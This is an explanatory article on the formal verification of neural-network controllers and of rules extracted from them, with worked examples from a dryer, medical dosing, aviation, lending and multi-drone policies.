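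Some proofs don't need to follow the process step by step. If every state in a safe region leads to another state in that region, a process that starts there can never leave. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how to find a function that proves this kind of property. A program trains a second neural network to serve as the function, using samples of the plant's behaviour, and a solver then checks that the network meets the necessary conditions everywhere in the model.

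### Insulin and antibiotics

AIDANET is a neural controller that sets insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes. It imitates an older control algorithm but needs 11 Kb of storage instead of about 3,500 Kb. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* summarises a trial by Pryor and colleagues, in which six adults used AIDANET for one week and their usual commercial systems for another. With AIDANET, their glucose was in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL 67.7 per cent of the time and below it 1.6 per cent of the time. Their mean glucose was 161 mg/dL with AIDANET and 168 mg/dL with their usual systems.

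On past data, 99 per cent of the network's small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the older algorithm's, and the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. These results are encouraging, but they only measure how closely the network matched the older algorithm on a limited set of readings, and six people will have few rare emergencies in one week. A solver could check a requirement such as "no insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL" for every possible input.

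That would still not prove that a patient's glucose stays above 70 mg/dL, because glucose also depends on meals and the patient's body. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) presents a non-neural insulin controller and proves that it keeps glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL in a standard mathematical model of a patient, as long as meals stay within assumed bounds.

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that covers both a neural controller for dosing the antibiotic vancomycin and a model of the patient. The controller is a ReLU network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, trained on simulated patients. Every 12 hours it chooses a dose based on the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Too high a concentration can damage the kidneys, so the requirement is that the concentration never exceeds a limit.

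In the patient model, a dose D raises the concentration after time t by

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where kₐ and kₑ describe how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is a volume. The peak comes at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ). For a given patient, its height is a fixed multiple m of the dose. The requirement on the network is therefore linear. If the concentration is c when the network chooses the dose, then c + mD must not exceed the limit. With a limit of 20, a concentration of 14 and m equal to 4 per gram, for example, the network may give at most 1.5 grams.

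The solver Marabou checks this condition for all concentrations up to the limit and for stated ranges of the other inputs, such as ages from 18 to 89. Sirman and colleagues prove the rest in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Each new dose comes after the previous one has peaked, so the amount already in the blood can only fall. The new dose adds at most mD, and the total stays within the limit until the next dose. The same argument then applies to that dose, so the proof covers any number of doses.

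The proof doesn't show that the controller is ready for patients. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well it treats infections, and a network that gave almost no drug would meet the same requirement. The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug, but hospitals normally give vancomycin for severe infections through a drip. The Rocq proof assumes that Marabou's answer is correct, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof.

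### When the model of the plant is wrong

Every closed-loop proof depends on its model of the plant. The usual way to address this is to prove the requirement for a range of models. In the earlier dryer example, the rules met the requirement with a heat loss of 1 °C between readings but not with 0.5 °C. A proof attempt covering both values would have failed and exposed the problem.

Wider ranges make proofs harder, and better measurements can narrow only some of them. Abate separates uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce, from disturbances that data cannot remove. Neither includes faults left out of the model, such as a blocked air filter, so a manufacturer with a closed-loop proof would still have good reason to dry some test batches and monitor the process.

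### What aviation standards expect

Aircraft software normally has to follow the standard DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Clavière and colleagues, some of whom work for the aerospace company Collins, argue that the standard cannot be applied to neural networks. It requires evidence that the software behaves exactly as specified, but a network's specification is usually a set of examples, which leaves the correct output undefined for most inputs. Even with a complete specification, training would not guarantee a network that meets it. They propose proving instead that the system as a whole is safe.

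The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken an interest in such proofs. In April 2023 it published a report with Collins, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. Collins proposed the competition's task on the remaining life of aircraft components. It cites the report there and describes checks of a network's correctness and robustness as crucial for showing that the network has no unintended functions. However, the report is not a certification rule and does not commit EASA to accepting a proof in place of other evidence.

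The Collins task includes requirements of the form "if the inputs are in these ranges, the output is in that range". These are rules in this report's sense, except that engineers wrote them first and then tried to prove them on the network.

### Cost

Katz and colleagues show that proving properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Defenders argue that controllers are often small and that the worst cases are rare in practice. The competition's results support this view for networks with a few inputs. Computing time is still a serious problem for large image networks. In tests before the competition, α,β-CROWN failed to settle about 5 per cent of 60,000 cases within 1,000 seconds each, although the networks had been trained to be provably robust.

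When a proof would take too much computation, engineers can still search for violations. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) calls this falsification and notes that it finds bugs well but gives weaker guarantees. If the search finds no violation, an inspector learns little more than from a long test.

### Requirements for images and text

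A solver needs a precise requirement, and for some inputs nobody can write one. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) give the example of a road lane, which is hard to define in terms of pixels. They add that the vehicle itself still has a clear requirement, which is to stay in its lane.

Hsieh and colleagues replace the image network with a readable description made of linear pieces. For each true position of the car, the description gives a range of estimates that the network might produce. The method makes these ranges as large as it can while keeping the car safe, and another program then checks that the car stays in its lane with any estimate in the range. They measure how often the real network's estimates fall within these ranges, without proving that this always happens. Agreement is above 90 per cent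 in some conditions but much weaker in others. The method therefore brings back the problem of fidelity that direct proofs were supposed to avoid.

Text raises a similar problem. One competition task concerns networks that recognise certain sentences, such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human. Its designers rewrote each sentence in several ways, converted every version into 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. The network had to classify every point in the box correctly. The two leading tools settled all 1,080 cases, and the network failed in 662 of them. But many points in a box may not correspond to any sentence, so it is unclear how many of these failures a user could cause. A successful proof also does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box.

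### Requirements nobody thought of

A proof shows only that a network satisfies the property being checked. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of ACAS Xu, but a network could satisfy all ten and still give dangerous advice in a situation that none of them covers. Checking more properties helps, but only if people can identify which ones to add.

Extracted rules could suggest what to check, even to people who would never accept them as evidence. For example, after seeing the lending rules from Bene1 reject an applicant for having a higher income, an inspector could use a solver to try to prove that the network never does this. The solver would check two copies of the network, given the same applicant with different incomes. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could prove such properties only for small networks. The competition's format for requirements, introduced in 2026, supports these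 comparisons directly.

For this purpose, the rules don't have to be very faithful. If a strange rule doesn't match the network's behaviour, the inspector has lost only the time it took to check. Low fidelity is still a drawback, because the rules may omit the behaviour the inspector most needs to ask about.

Solvers can also test how closely a readable description matches the network. The taxiing task in the competition compares a neural network controller with a set of linear formulas, each for its own region, and requires the network's output to stay within a stated margin of the formula. Nine tools settled all 60 cases. The margin held in 59, and in the other the tools found an input where the network's output fell outside it.

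## The case for putting the rules in control

With both proofs about a network and checks of its extracted rules, the network still makes the decisions. If the rules made the decisions instead, an inspector would no longer have to ask whether they match the network. Engineers can either train a readable model from the start or extract rules from a network and run them in its place.

### Rudin's argument

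Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* for training a readable model from the start whenever a decision has serious consequences.

1. An "explanation" of a black box is usually a second model that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour. An extracted rule set is one example.
2. If the second model always agreed with the black box, it could make every decision, and nobody would need the black box.
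3. If the two sometimes disagree, the explanation is wrong in those cases. With 90 per cent agreement, one explanation in ten is wrong.
4. We don't know which ones are wrong, so we can't fully trust any of them, or the black box they are meant to justify.
5. We should therefore use a model that people can read directly.

Rudin adds that two models can produce the same outputs from different variables. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica imitated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can imitate a score that doesn't.

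The conclusion also depends on a factual premise, that readable models perform about as well as opaque ones. Rudin's main example is a list of three rules that performs about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS needs over 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1 per cent of them wrong, about 73 per cent of the forms contain at least one error.

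A program called CORELS found the three rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty λ for each rule. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1 per cent of the training cases to be included.

COMPAS is a weak comparison, though. Experts designed it, and Rudin notes that it would be readable if its owner published it. Matching this proprietary model with three rules therefore doesn't show that rules can match a neural network. Rudin bases the broader claim partly on experience. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on the same data. The team gained much more by reading the models to find faults in the data and then correcting them.

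### Replies to Rudin

Craven and Shavlik's networks were more accurate than C4.5 trees on all four tasks, which counts against putting the rules in control. Rudin answers that older programs such as C4.5 choose conditions one at a time and may use 200 when five would be enough.

*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) partly tests this answer. It compares trees at most four levels deep on an optical recognition task with 64 inputs and ten classes. CART, which also chooses conditions one at a time, reached 53.2 per cent accuracy. A method that searches over whole trees reached 65.2 per cent, and the paper's own method, which uses oblique conditions, reached 93.3 per cent. Better search helped, but oblique conditions seem to have helped more. However, a condition that combines 64 inputs is hardly readable.

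The argument also has logical gaps. An explanation can be incomplete but still correct: Thrun's rules for the robot arm leave many settings uncovered, but each rule comes with a proof that the network obeys it. A rule set can also match a network everywhere without making the network unnecessary. The exact rules for a ReLU network may run into the millions, and then the network is the more practical way to compute the same function. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts controllers into equivalent decision trees to study how the conversion affects verification.

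Medicines regulators would probably reject the step from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box, because they base their trust on tests.

Rudin accepts that companies profit from secret models and that readable ones take more time and expertise to build, but argues that in serious decisions the harm from a flawed model outweighs the extra work. One of Rudin's proposals would forbid black boxes for certain decisions if an equally good readable model exists. A milder one would require companies to report how well readable models perform on the same task. The milder proposal would also work for controllers, since the manufacturer of a dryer network could report the drying time and energy use of the best decision tree it could train.

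The argument is most convincing for decisions such as loans, where there are a few dozen meaningful inputs and the law requires reasons to be given. Rudin's evidence comes from predictions, not from controllers in a feedback loop, so it does not establish whether readable controllers can perform as well as networks.

### Trees trained as controllers

Reinforcement learning usually improves a controller through many tiny adjustments. This is difficult with a tree, because moving a threshold slightly leaves most decisions unchanged and so gives little information about which adjustments would help. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that chooses actions with the real tree but calculates the adjustments as if the tree's yes-or-no answers changed smoothly. A neural network estimates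 future rewards during training but is not part of the finished controller.

The table shows average rewards over 25 runs, where higher is better. The extracted trees were trained with a form of DAgger to copy the network in the last column.

| Task | SYMPOL tree | Extracted tree, depth 5 | Extracted tree, depth 8 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
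| Swinging up a two-part arm | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |
| Landing a spacecraft | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |

The SYMPOL trees had about 50 nodes on average, compared with 60 and 292 for the two sizes of extracted tree. Direct training clearly beat extraction on the pendulum and roughly matched it on the arm and the car. On the landing task, every tree did far worse than the network.

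Oblique trees can close this last gap. Panda and colleagues write an oblique tree as a ReLU network that gives the same output for every input, so they can train the network with ordinary methods and convert it back into a tree. Their tree for the landing task had 32 leaves and scored 252.5, while a network with as many parameters scored 245. A VIPER tree of the same height scored 86.7, and VIPER needed more than 1,300 leaves for a comparable score. On a simulated two-legged robot, the oblique tree scored 325 and the network 315. A larger network might have done better than either.

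The landing tree has only 31 questions, but each combines eight measurements, so there are 279 numbers to read. Knowledge of the process can sometimes make such slanted conditions easier to understand. For the pole on the cart, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* adds an input called "pole urgency", the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular speed. A single question about urgency then gives a slanted boundary that an engineer can interpret.

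Marton and colleagues also describe finding a fault that was not visible in the scores by reading a tree. An agent in a simulated grid had to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and at first the goal and the lava each stayed in a fixed position. The tree solved this task consistently, but its rules showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and not to step into lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. The networks had the same fault. After retraining with random positions, the tree solved the new grids as well.

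Some methods find tree controllers without training them by small adjustments. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) uses search, and needs neither a network to copy nor a formal model of the process. *SPOT* (2025) optimises trees of limited size and aims to handle processes with more states than earlier exact methods could.

### Running the extracted rules

When engineers run the extracted rules, they use the network only to produce those rules. Suppose the dryer network sets the heater to 12 per cent at 64 °C and the extracted rules set it to 9 per cent. If the network runs the dryer, this difference is a safety problem, because an inspector who checks the rules is checking the wrong heater power. Running the dryer on the rules avoids this problem, because the heater gets the 9 per cent that the inspector checked. The difference may still reduce performance by making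 the granules take longer to dry.

This reasoning holds only if the requirements cover everything that matters for safety. The network may have learned to heat sticky granules gently even though no requirement mentions them. Rules that omit this behaviour would pass every check and could still damage the product.

Extracted rules can control a system well even when their fidelity to the original network is low, as a power-grid experiment shows. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to relieve overloaded lines in a simulated grid by switching connections at its 14 substations. They then extracted a tree with 100 leaves from the network's decisions in stressed situations. The tree matched the network's top-ranked action in only 78.3 per cent of test states, which would make it poor evidence about the network.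 But it kept the grid running to the end of 59 of 100 three-week test episodes, compared with 37 for the network.

The tree may have outperformed the network in part because the network chose its actions partly at random and was probably not fully trained. In one episode the tree also briefly loaded a line to more than 120 per cent of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds describe the tree as a candidate controller that still needs independent limits on its actions.

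Other extracted trees perform much worse than the networks they came from. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, trees with up to 1,024 leaves scored 5,023 on half-cheetah, compared with the network's 8,898, and 1,815 on a walking robot, compared with the network's 3,917. Small trees may be enough for slower processes. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) extracts trees with 3 to 31 questions. With enough questions, trees grown step by step came closer to the teacher network's daily reward than trees with every level filled.

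### Checking the rules in the loop

Engineers still need to check rules together with the process they control, however the rules were obtained, and a high average reward is no substitute for that check. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) checked six decision trees for balancing a pole on a cart, three from VIPER and three from SYMPOL, all with average rewards of at least 490 out of 500. All six passed for the first ten steps, the period that Bastani and colleagues had covered in their proof, but none passed for 200 steps, and the proof for one tree reached only step 27.

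Some of the proofs may have failed only because the regions were overestimated, but for two of the VIPER trees, König and colleagues found actual runs in which the controller failed. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states. A test of 1,000 random runs would have had about a 1 in 8,300 chance of revealing the fault.

These checks cover the process only at the moments when the controller acts. If a dryer takes a reading every five seconds, the air could go above 70 °C after one reading and drop back before the next. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) presented the first method for tree controllers that also covers the time between readings. Much like the closed-loop method for ACAS Xu, it calculates the region that the process can pass through between readings. Where a question in the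 tree divides the set of possible states, the method follows each part down its own branch.

If a further reading adds no new states, the proof holds for unlimited time. This happened with a cart-pole tree in Schilling and colleagues' slides. The tree pushes the cart left if the pole's angle is at most −0.014 or its angular speed is at most −0.201, and otherwise pushes it right. Their program proved in under a minute that, in the model, this rule balances the pole forever from the chosen starting states.

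The method also took at most 6.5 minutes to verify a 177-node tree that flies a simulated quadrotor through a narrow corridor. An earlier proof for the network that the tree imitates had to split the starting states into 16 parts, each taking 10 to 59 minutes.

Trees are not always easier to verify in a loop, though. Two almost identical readings can lead a tree to very different actions, so the set of possible states may keep splitting, into as many as ℓᵏ parts after k readings for a tree with ℓ leaves. Schilling and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every case over unlimited time, even for very simple processes. Their first attempt to verify a tree that has to swing a pole up from a hanging position failed. A small tree is easy to read, but people can't tell from reading it how the process will behave.

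### Repairs and revalidation

A failed check can help to improve the controller. Bastani and colleagues had left automatic repair as an open problem, and VESPA addresses it by tracing each possible failure back to earlier states and retraining the tree from there. None of the 12 original trees passed the check on a task that involved driving a car out of a valley. After retraining, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car always reaches the top within 200 steps, compared with 46 without the traced states.

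On the cart-pole task, retraining extended the average proof from 64 steps to at least 93, but the average reward fell from 496 to 423. Most runs stopped because the verification program ran out of memory.

Every repair creates a new controller that needs a new check. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives an example with small networks whose weights a language model wrote. In one run, a repair raised the network's agreement with the best actions to 98.4 per cent but broke a safety requirement that a further repair had to restore.

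Even removing rules can have surprising effects. When *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* shrank a tree for a spacecraft landing task from 1,024 leaves to 116, the average reward fell from 237 to 138. At 32 leaves it was back up to 206, though results varied widely between runs.

Readable rules make a change easier to assess. If an engineer lowers the heater's switch-off temperature from 72 to 70 °C, anyone can see which rule changed and which written limits it concerns. The engineer still has to redo the proof for the whole loop, because a small change to one rule can alter all the later states. A decision tree learned from data would presumably also fall under the draft Annex 22, so a drug manufacturer could not avoid testing on independent data by replacing its network with a tree.

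### Images and other raw signals

Rules work much better on named measurements than on pixels. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, an oblique tree from Panda and colleagues classified 96.2 per cent of images correctly. A hybrid with small neural networks inside its tree reached 98.1 per cent, making about half as many mistakes. The oblique tree is also hard to read, because each test in it can combine hundreds of pixels.

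A common way around this is to have the tree use objects as inputs instead of pixels. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a tree that uses the positions of objects in the image. A tree for tablet inspection could similarly use the length and position of a crack, but another program, probably a network, would have to measure the crack first. A proof about the tree would then not cover cracks that this program misses.

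### Choosing between the two forms

Training a readable model from the start is the better choice when the inputs are few and meaningful and a small tree or rule list performs about as well as a network. Many lending decisions and simple controllers fit this description. Starting with a readable model also avoids building a network only to discard it.

Extraction makes more sense when a good network already exists, or when direct training keeps producing poor controllers. Since the final rules have to pass the same checks either way, a manufacturer with a simulator could try both methods and keep the better controller.

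If both kinds of rules perform much worse than the network, as the extracted trees did on the running and walking robots, it may be wiser to keep the network and prove requirements on it directly. A few readable rules could also be added to override the network, like the software that blocks settings outside a design space. König and colleagues call this shielding. The safety proof then applies to the shield, which has to stay in place as long as the network runs.

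## Whether a result about the rules holds for the network

When engineers leave a network in control, checking its extracted rules is useful only if the result also holds for the network. People who extract rules and people who prove requirements directly on the network disagree mainly about when the result holds. If the check finds a breach in the rules, one query shows whether the network has it too, but if the rules pass, it is harder to tell whether the network also complies.

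### A rule set that passes and a network that fails

Suppose a neural controller for a dryer receives the moisture of the granules, m, from 0 to 10 per cent, and the air temperature, T, from 20 to 70 °C. It sets the heater power, u, in per cent:

u = ReLU(ReLU(10m − 20) − 4·ReLU(T − 50))

Here ReLU(z) means max(0, z). The power rises by 10 points for each point of moisture above 2 per cent and falls by 4 points for each degree above 50 °C, but it never goes below zero. The requirement is that the power is at most 20 per cent whenever the air is at 60 °C or above.

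With only three ReLU units, we can find the exact rules by working out when each unit is on:

- If m ≤ 2, then u = 0.
- If m > 2 and T ≤ 50, then u = 10m − 20.
- If m > 2, T > 50 and 4T < 10m + 180, then u = 10m − 4T + 180.
- If m > 2, T > 50 and 4T ≥ 10m + 180, then u = 0.

Only the third rule can break the requirement. At 60 °C it gives a power of 10m − 60, which is above 20 when the moisture is above 8 per cent. At 65 °C it gives 10m − 80, which reaches 20 only at the maximum moisture of 10 per cent. The breaches fill a triangle with (moisture, temperature) corners at (8, 60), (10, 60) and (10, 65). The worst breach is at 10 per cent moisture and 60 °C, where the power is 40 per cent, twice the limit.

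Now suppose someone extracts simpler rules, which only predict whether the power is above 20 per cent:

- If T ≥ 60, the power is at most 20 per cent.
- If T < 60, m > 4 and 10m − 4T + 160 > 0, the power is above 20 per cent.
- Otherwise, the power is at most 20 per cent.

These rules disagree with the network only inside the triangle. The triangle has an area of 5 and the full range of readings has an area of 10 × 50 = 500, so the rules have 99 per cent fidelity on readings drawn evenly from that range. The rules pass the check because the first rule is equivalent to the requirement, but the network still violates the requirement.

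This could easily happen by accident. Ninety-five per cent of the readings at 60 °C or above lead to a power of at most 20 per cent, so a tree learner that stops splitting when 95 per cent of the readings in a leaf belong to one class would produce this first rule.

### What a fidelity score can show

If the rules and the network disagree on a share p of inputs, the probability that they agree on all of n independent random inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 per cent, this probability first drops below 5 per cent at n = 299, so an inspector needs 299 agreeing samples to rule out a disagreement of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence. For other small values of p, the number needed is roughly 3/p, so no number of agreeing samples can show that the disagreement is zero.

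The result also applies only to the distribution the samples came from. If readings were drawn evenly from the dryer's whole range, the first 299 would probably include one in the triangle. Readings from the factory's log might not, because very wet granules and very hot air rarely occur together. The triangle would still matter when they did, for example when somebody loads a wet batch into a dryer that is still hot from the last one. If one logged reading in 100,000 falls in the triangle, the inspector needs about 300,000 independent readings for a 95 per cent chance of including one. A dryer that takes a reading every five seconds needs 17 days to produce that many, and consecutive readings are not independent.

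Drawing readings evenly becomes less effective as the number of sensors grows. Suppose the network misbehaves in a region that spans a fifth of each sensor's range. With two sensors, the region makes up 4 per cent of all possible readings, and about 75 samples are enough. With ten sensors, it makes up about one ten-millionth, and the inspector needs about 29 million samples.

It helps to measure fidelity separately for the inputs that each requirement covers. The dryer rules have a fidelity of 99 per cent overall, but 95 per cent at 60 °C or above and zero for the readings where the network breaks the requirement. The inspector most needs this last figure, but nobody can calculate it without already knowing where the breaches are.

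The direction of the errors can matter more than their number. Suppose the rule set were cruder: "if the moisture is above 4 per cent, the power is above 20 per cent; otherwise it is at most 20 per cent". It would be wrong on 75 of the 500 units of area, so its fidelity would be only 85 per cent. But all its errors would overstate the power, so an inspector who relied on it would never miss a breach of the requirement. It would flag the whole triangle, along with a harmless area 11 times as large. The inspector would be safer with these rules than with the ones with 99 per cent fidelity.

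An over-approximation is a description that includes everything a system can do, and possibly more. Any safety result about an over-approximation also holds for the original system. But Hsieh and colleagues point out that somebody still has to prove that the description is an over-approximation.

Fidelity can be enough for a statistical requirement. The share of inputs on which the network breaks a limit is at most the share on which the rules break it plus the share on which the two disagree. If the dryer were allowed to exceed 20 per cent power in up to 2 per cent of hot and cold readings combined, rules that never did so and disagreed with the network on 1 per cent of those readings would show that the dryer complies. It would be simpler, though, to count the breaches in the network's outputs on the same sample.

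### Choosing rules that flatter the network

A manufacturer can also choose misleading rules on purpose, because many rule sets have similar fidelity and some look better than others. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with a program called LaundryML, which searches for rule lists that closely imitate an unfair model but treat groups of people more equally. For models trained on real data, it found high-fidelity lists that were considerably less unfair than the models they described.

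A rule list can agree with a network on most decisions and still miss a difference in how the network treats two groups. Suppose a network accepts 700 of 1,000 loan applicants from one group and 600 of 1,000 from another. A rule list copies these decisions, except that it rejects 50 of the accepted applicants in the first group and accepts 50 of the rejected applicants in the second. Its fidelity is 95 per cent, but it accepts 650 applicants from each group, so it doesn't show the network's gap of 10 percentage points.

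*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) extends these experiments to decision trees, logistic regression and several definitions of fairness. It also examines the fidelity of rule lists that are 50 per cent less unfair than the models they explain. An inspector can guard against fairwashing by measuring the gap between groups in the network's own decisions. If the inspector also wants rules, someone other than the manufacturer should extract them.

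### How hard it is to prove a rule

If fidelity is not enough, an alternative is to prove that each extracted rule holds for the network. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm shows that this problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. "Co-NP" means that whenever a rule is false, there is a short proof of its falsity that a computer can check quickly. Here, the proof states which units are on and which conditions hold at an input where the rule fails. The computer can then confirm that such an input exists by solving a set of linear inequalities. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in co-NP. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly.

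Wurm proves that checking rules is hard by turning logic puzzles into networks. Solving a puzzle means deciding whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and a hidden unit for each clause, and its output reaches 1 only if every clause is satisfied. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is then true exactly when the variables cannot satisfy all the clauses. A program that could quickly check every rule could therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind.

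The same result holds for interval rules, oblique rules, M-of-N rules and monotonicity rules such as "more moisture never lowers the heater power". Choosing a more readable form therefore does not remove the difficulty.

The statement "If the air is at 60 °C or above, the power is at most 20 per cent" could be an extracted rule or a requirement. Proving that it holds for the network is the same task in either case. This counts against the claim that extraction makes validation easier, and supports the view that the rules are unnecessary.

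One reasonable reply is that a rule covering a small region is often easier to prove than a requirement covering a large one, because fewer units switch on or off within the region. Another is that once someone has proved a set of rules, an inspector can compare it with new requirements, for example when a regulation changes, without returning to the network. Both replies assume that somebody proves the rules, which few of the extraction methods described so far attempt. Thrun's interval analysis is an exception, which Wurm seems to have missed in claiming to be the first to try to verify extracted rules.

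The hardness result also concerns the worst case. Proving or refuting a rule for the dryer's three units takes only a few lines of algebra.

### When rules can replace a network completely

Wurm's other main theorem concerns rule sets that describe a network completely. If a ReLU network obeys every rule in a finite, consistent and exhaustive set of interval, oblique or M-of-N rules, it must be constant, giving the same output for every input.

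In Wurm's definition, the "then" part of a rule refers only to the output, as in the dryer example's "the power is between 20 and 30 per cent". A finite set of rules has only finitely many combinations of "if" parts that can apply to a reading, and all readings with the same combination have the same permitted outputs. If the rules are exhaustive, each combination permits only one output, so the network can produce only finitely many different outputs. But a ReLU network's output varies continuously, without jumps, so if it takes only finitely many values, it must be the same for every reading.

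Wurm's own proof alters the network slightly. If the network is not constant, its output varies within some small box of inputs where the same rules apply throughout. For inputs in this box, Wurm shifts the point at which the network is evaluated, keeping it within the box. The altered network gives different outputs for some inputs but still obeys every rule, so the rules do not determine the original network.

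An ordinary decision tree can't exactly match a controller whose output varies continuously. If neighbouring leaves set the heater to 10 and 30 per cent, the tree's output jumps by 20 points at the boundary between them. The network's output doesn't jump, so near the boundary the tree must be wrong by about 10 points or more on at least one side.

The theorem does not cover rules whose outputs depend on the inputs, so it limits rule extraction less than it seems to. The dryer's four exact rules are of this kind, and they are consistent and exhaustive even though its network is far from constant. A formula such as "u = 10m − 20" gives infinitely many outputs within a single region.

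Networks that choose from a fixed list of actions are another exception, because their final choice does jump from one action to another. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* gives an algorithm that converts any controller that picks its highest-scoring action into an equivalent tree. A result about the tree therefore also holds for the network, without any need to measure fidelity. On two standard control tasks, proofs about the trees took significantly less time than proofs about the networks.

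Validation rarely requires a complete replacement for the network. The rule "if T ≥ 65, the power is at most 20 per cent" is true of the dryer network and is enough to check the requirement for the hottest readings. It doesn't specify whether the power is 5 or 15 per cent, but the requirement doesn't depend on that. Wurm's theorem rules out a finite list that fixes every output in this form, but still allows a finite list of true bounds.

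### A test with drones

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) tests how well results about the rules carry over to the network when the rules are very faithful but nobody has proved that they match it. Farooq and Iqbal trained networks to steer five simulated drones, which have 200 steps to capture three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves in one of four directions, and it can send one of 128 messages to the drones within eight cells.

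Farooq and Iqbal fitted decision trees to 100,000 of the networks' decisions. On another 20,000 decisions, the trees' fidelity was 97.9 per cent with 50 hand-designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target, but 78.2 per cent with the raw readings alone. The trees had about 1,800 forks at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20, where fidelity rose to 98.3 per cent.

The researchers then translated the trees into a format for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and tested them against 18 requirements. The trees met 16, including all five that concern safety. They failed the other two because they did not capture all the targets often enough and did not divide up the work as clearly as the researchers wanted.

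To find out whether these results also held for the networks, Farooq and Iqbal simulated 10,000 missions with the original networks in control. The table shows the share of missions in which each event occurred.

| Event | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Drone leaves the grid | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 |
| Drones always keep their distance | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 |
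| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 |
| All targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 |

The safety figures in the table match to within 0.6 points. The larger differences for the last two events did not change any verdict, since 48.2 per cent is below the required 50. This is encouraging evidence that checks on faithful rules can be useful for assessing a network.

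Farooq and Iqbal explain the close match by where the disagreements occurred. Only 7 per cent were in close encounters, with another drone within two cells, while 68 per cent were in crowded areas with at least three drones in range. This is plausible, but it depends on how common close encounters are. If they make up 7 per cent of all situations, the trees are as faithful there as elsewhere, but if they make up 1 per cent, the trees disagree with the networks in about 15 per cent of them.

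Fidelity alone would not have guaranteed the network's safety here. Farooq and Iqbal prove that the network's probability of an accident is at most the tree's probability plus the number of steps times the disagreement rate. With 200 steps and 2.1 per cent disagreement, the second term is 420 per cent, so they call the bound vacuous. The bound would guarantee a collision probability below 1 per cent only if the disagreement rate were at most 0.0035 per cent. DAgger tries to limit this same growth of copying errors in a feedback loop.

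The evidence about the networks therefore comes from the simulations. They would be just as convincing without the extracted trees, and they already put the collision rate well below 1 per cent. The trees may still help people understand the drones' behaviour. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors look at parts of a tree with 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions.

### An error larger than the limit

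The calculation for the trees also has weaknesses. PRISM can't handle all the drones at once, so Farooq and Iqbal calculate the collision probability for each pair and add the results. This sum can't be too low if the probability for each pair is right. But these probabilities depend on a statistical model of how the other drones behave, which the researchers estimated from 1,000 simulated missions.

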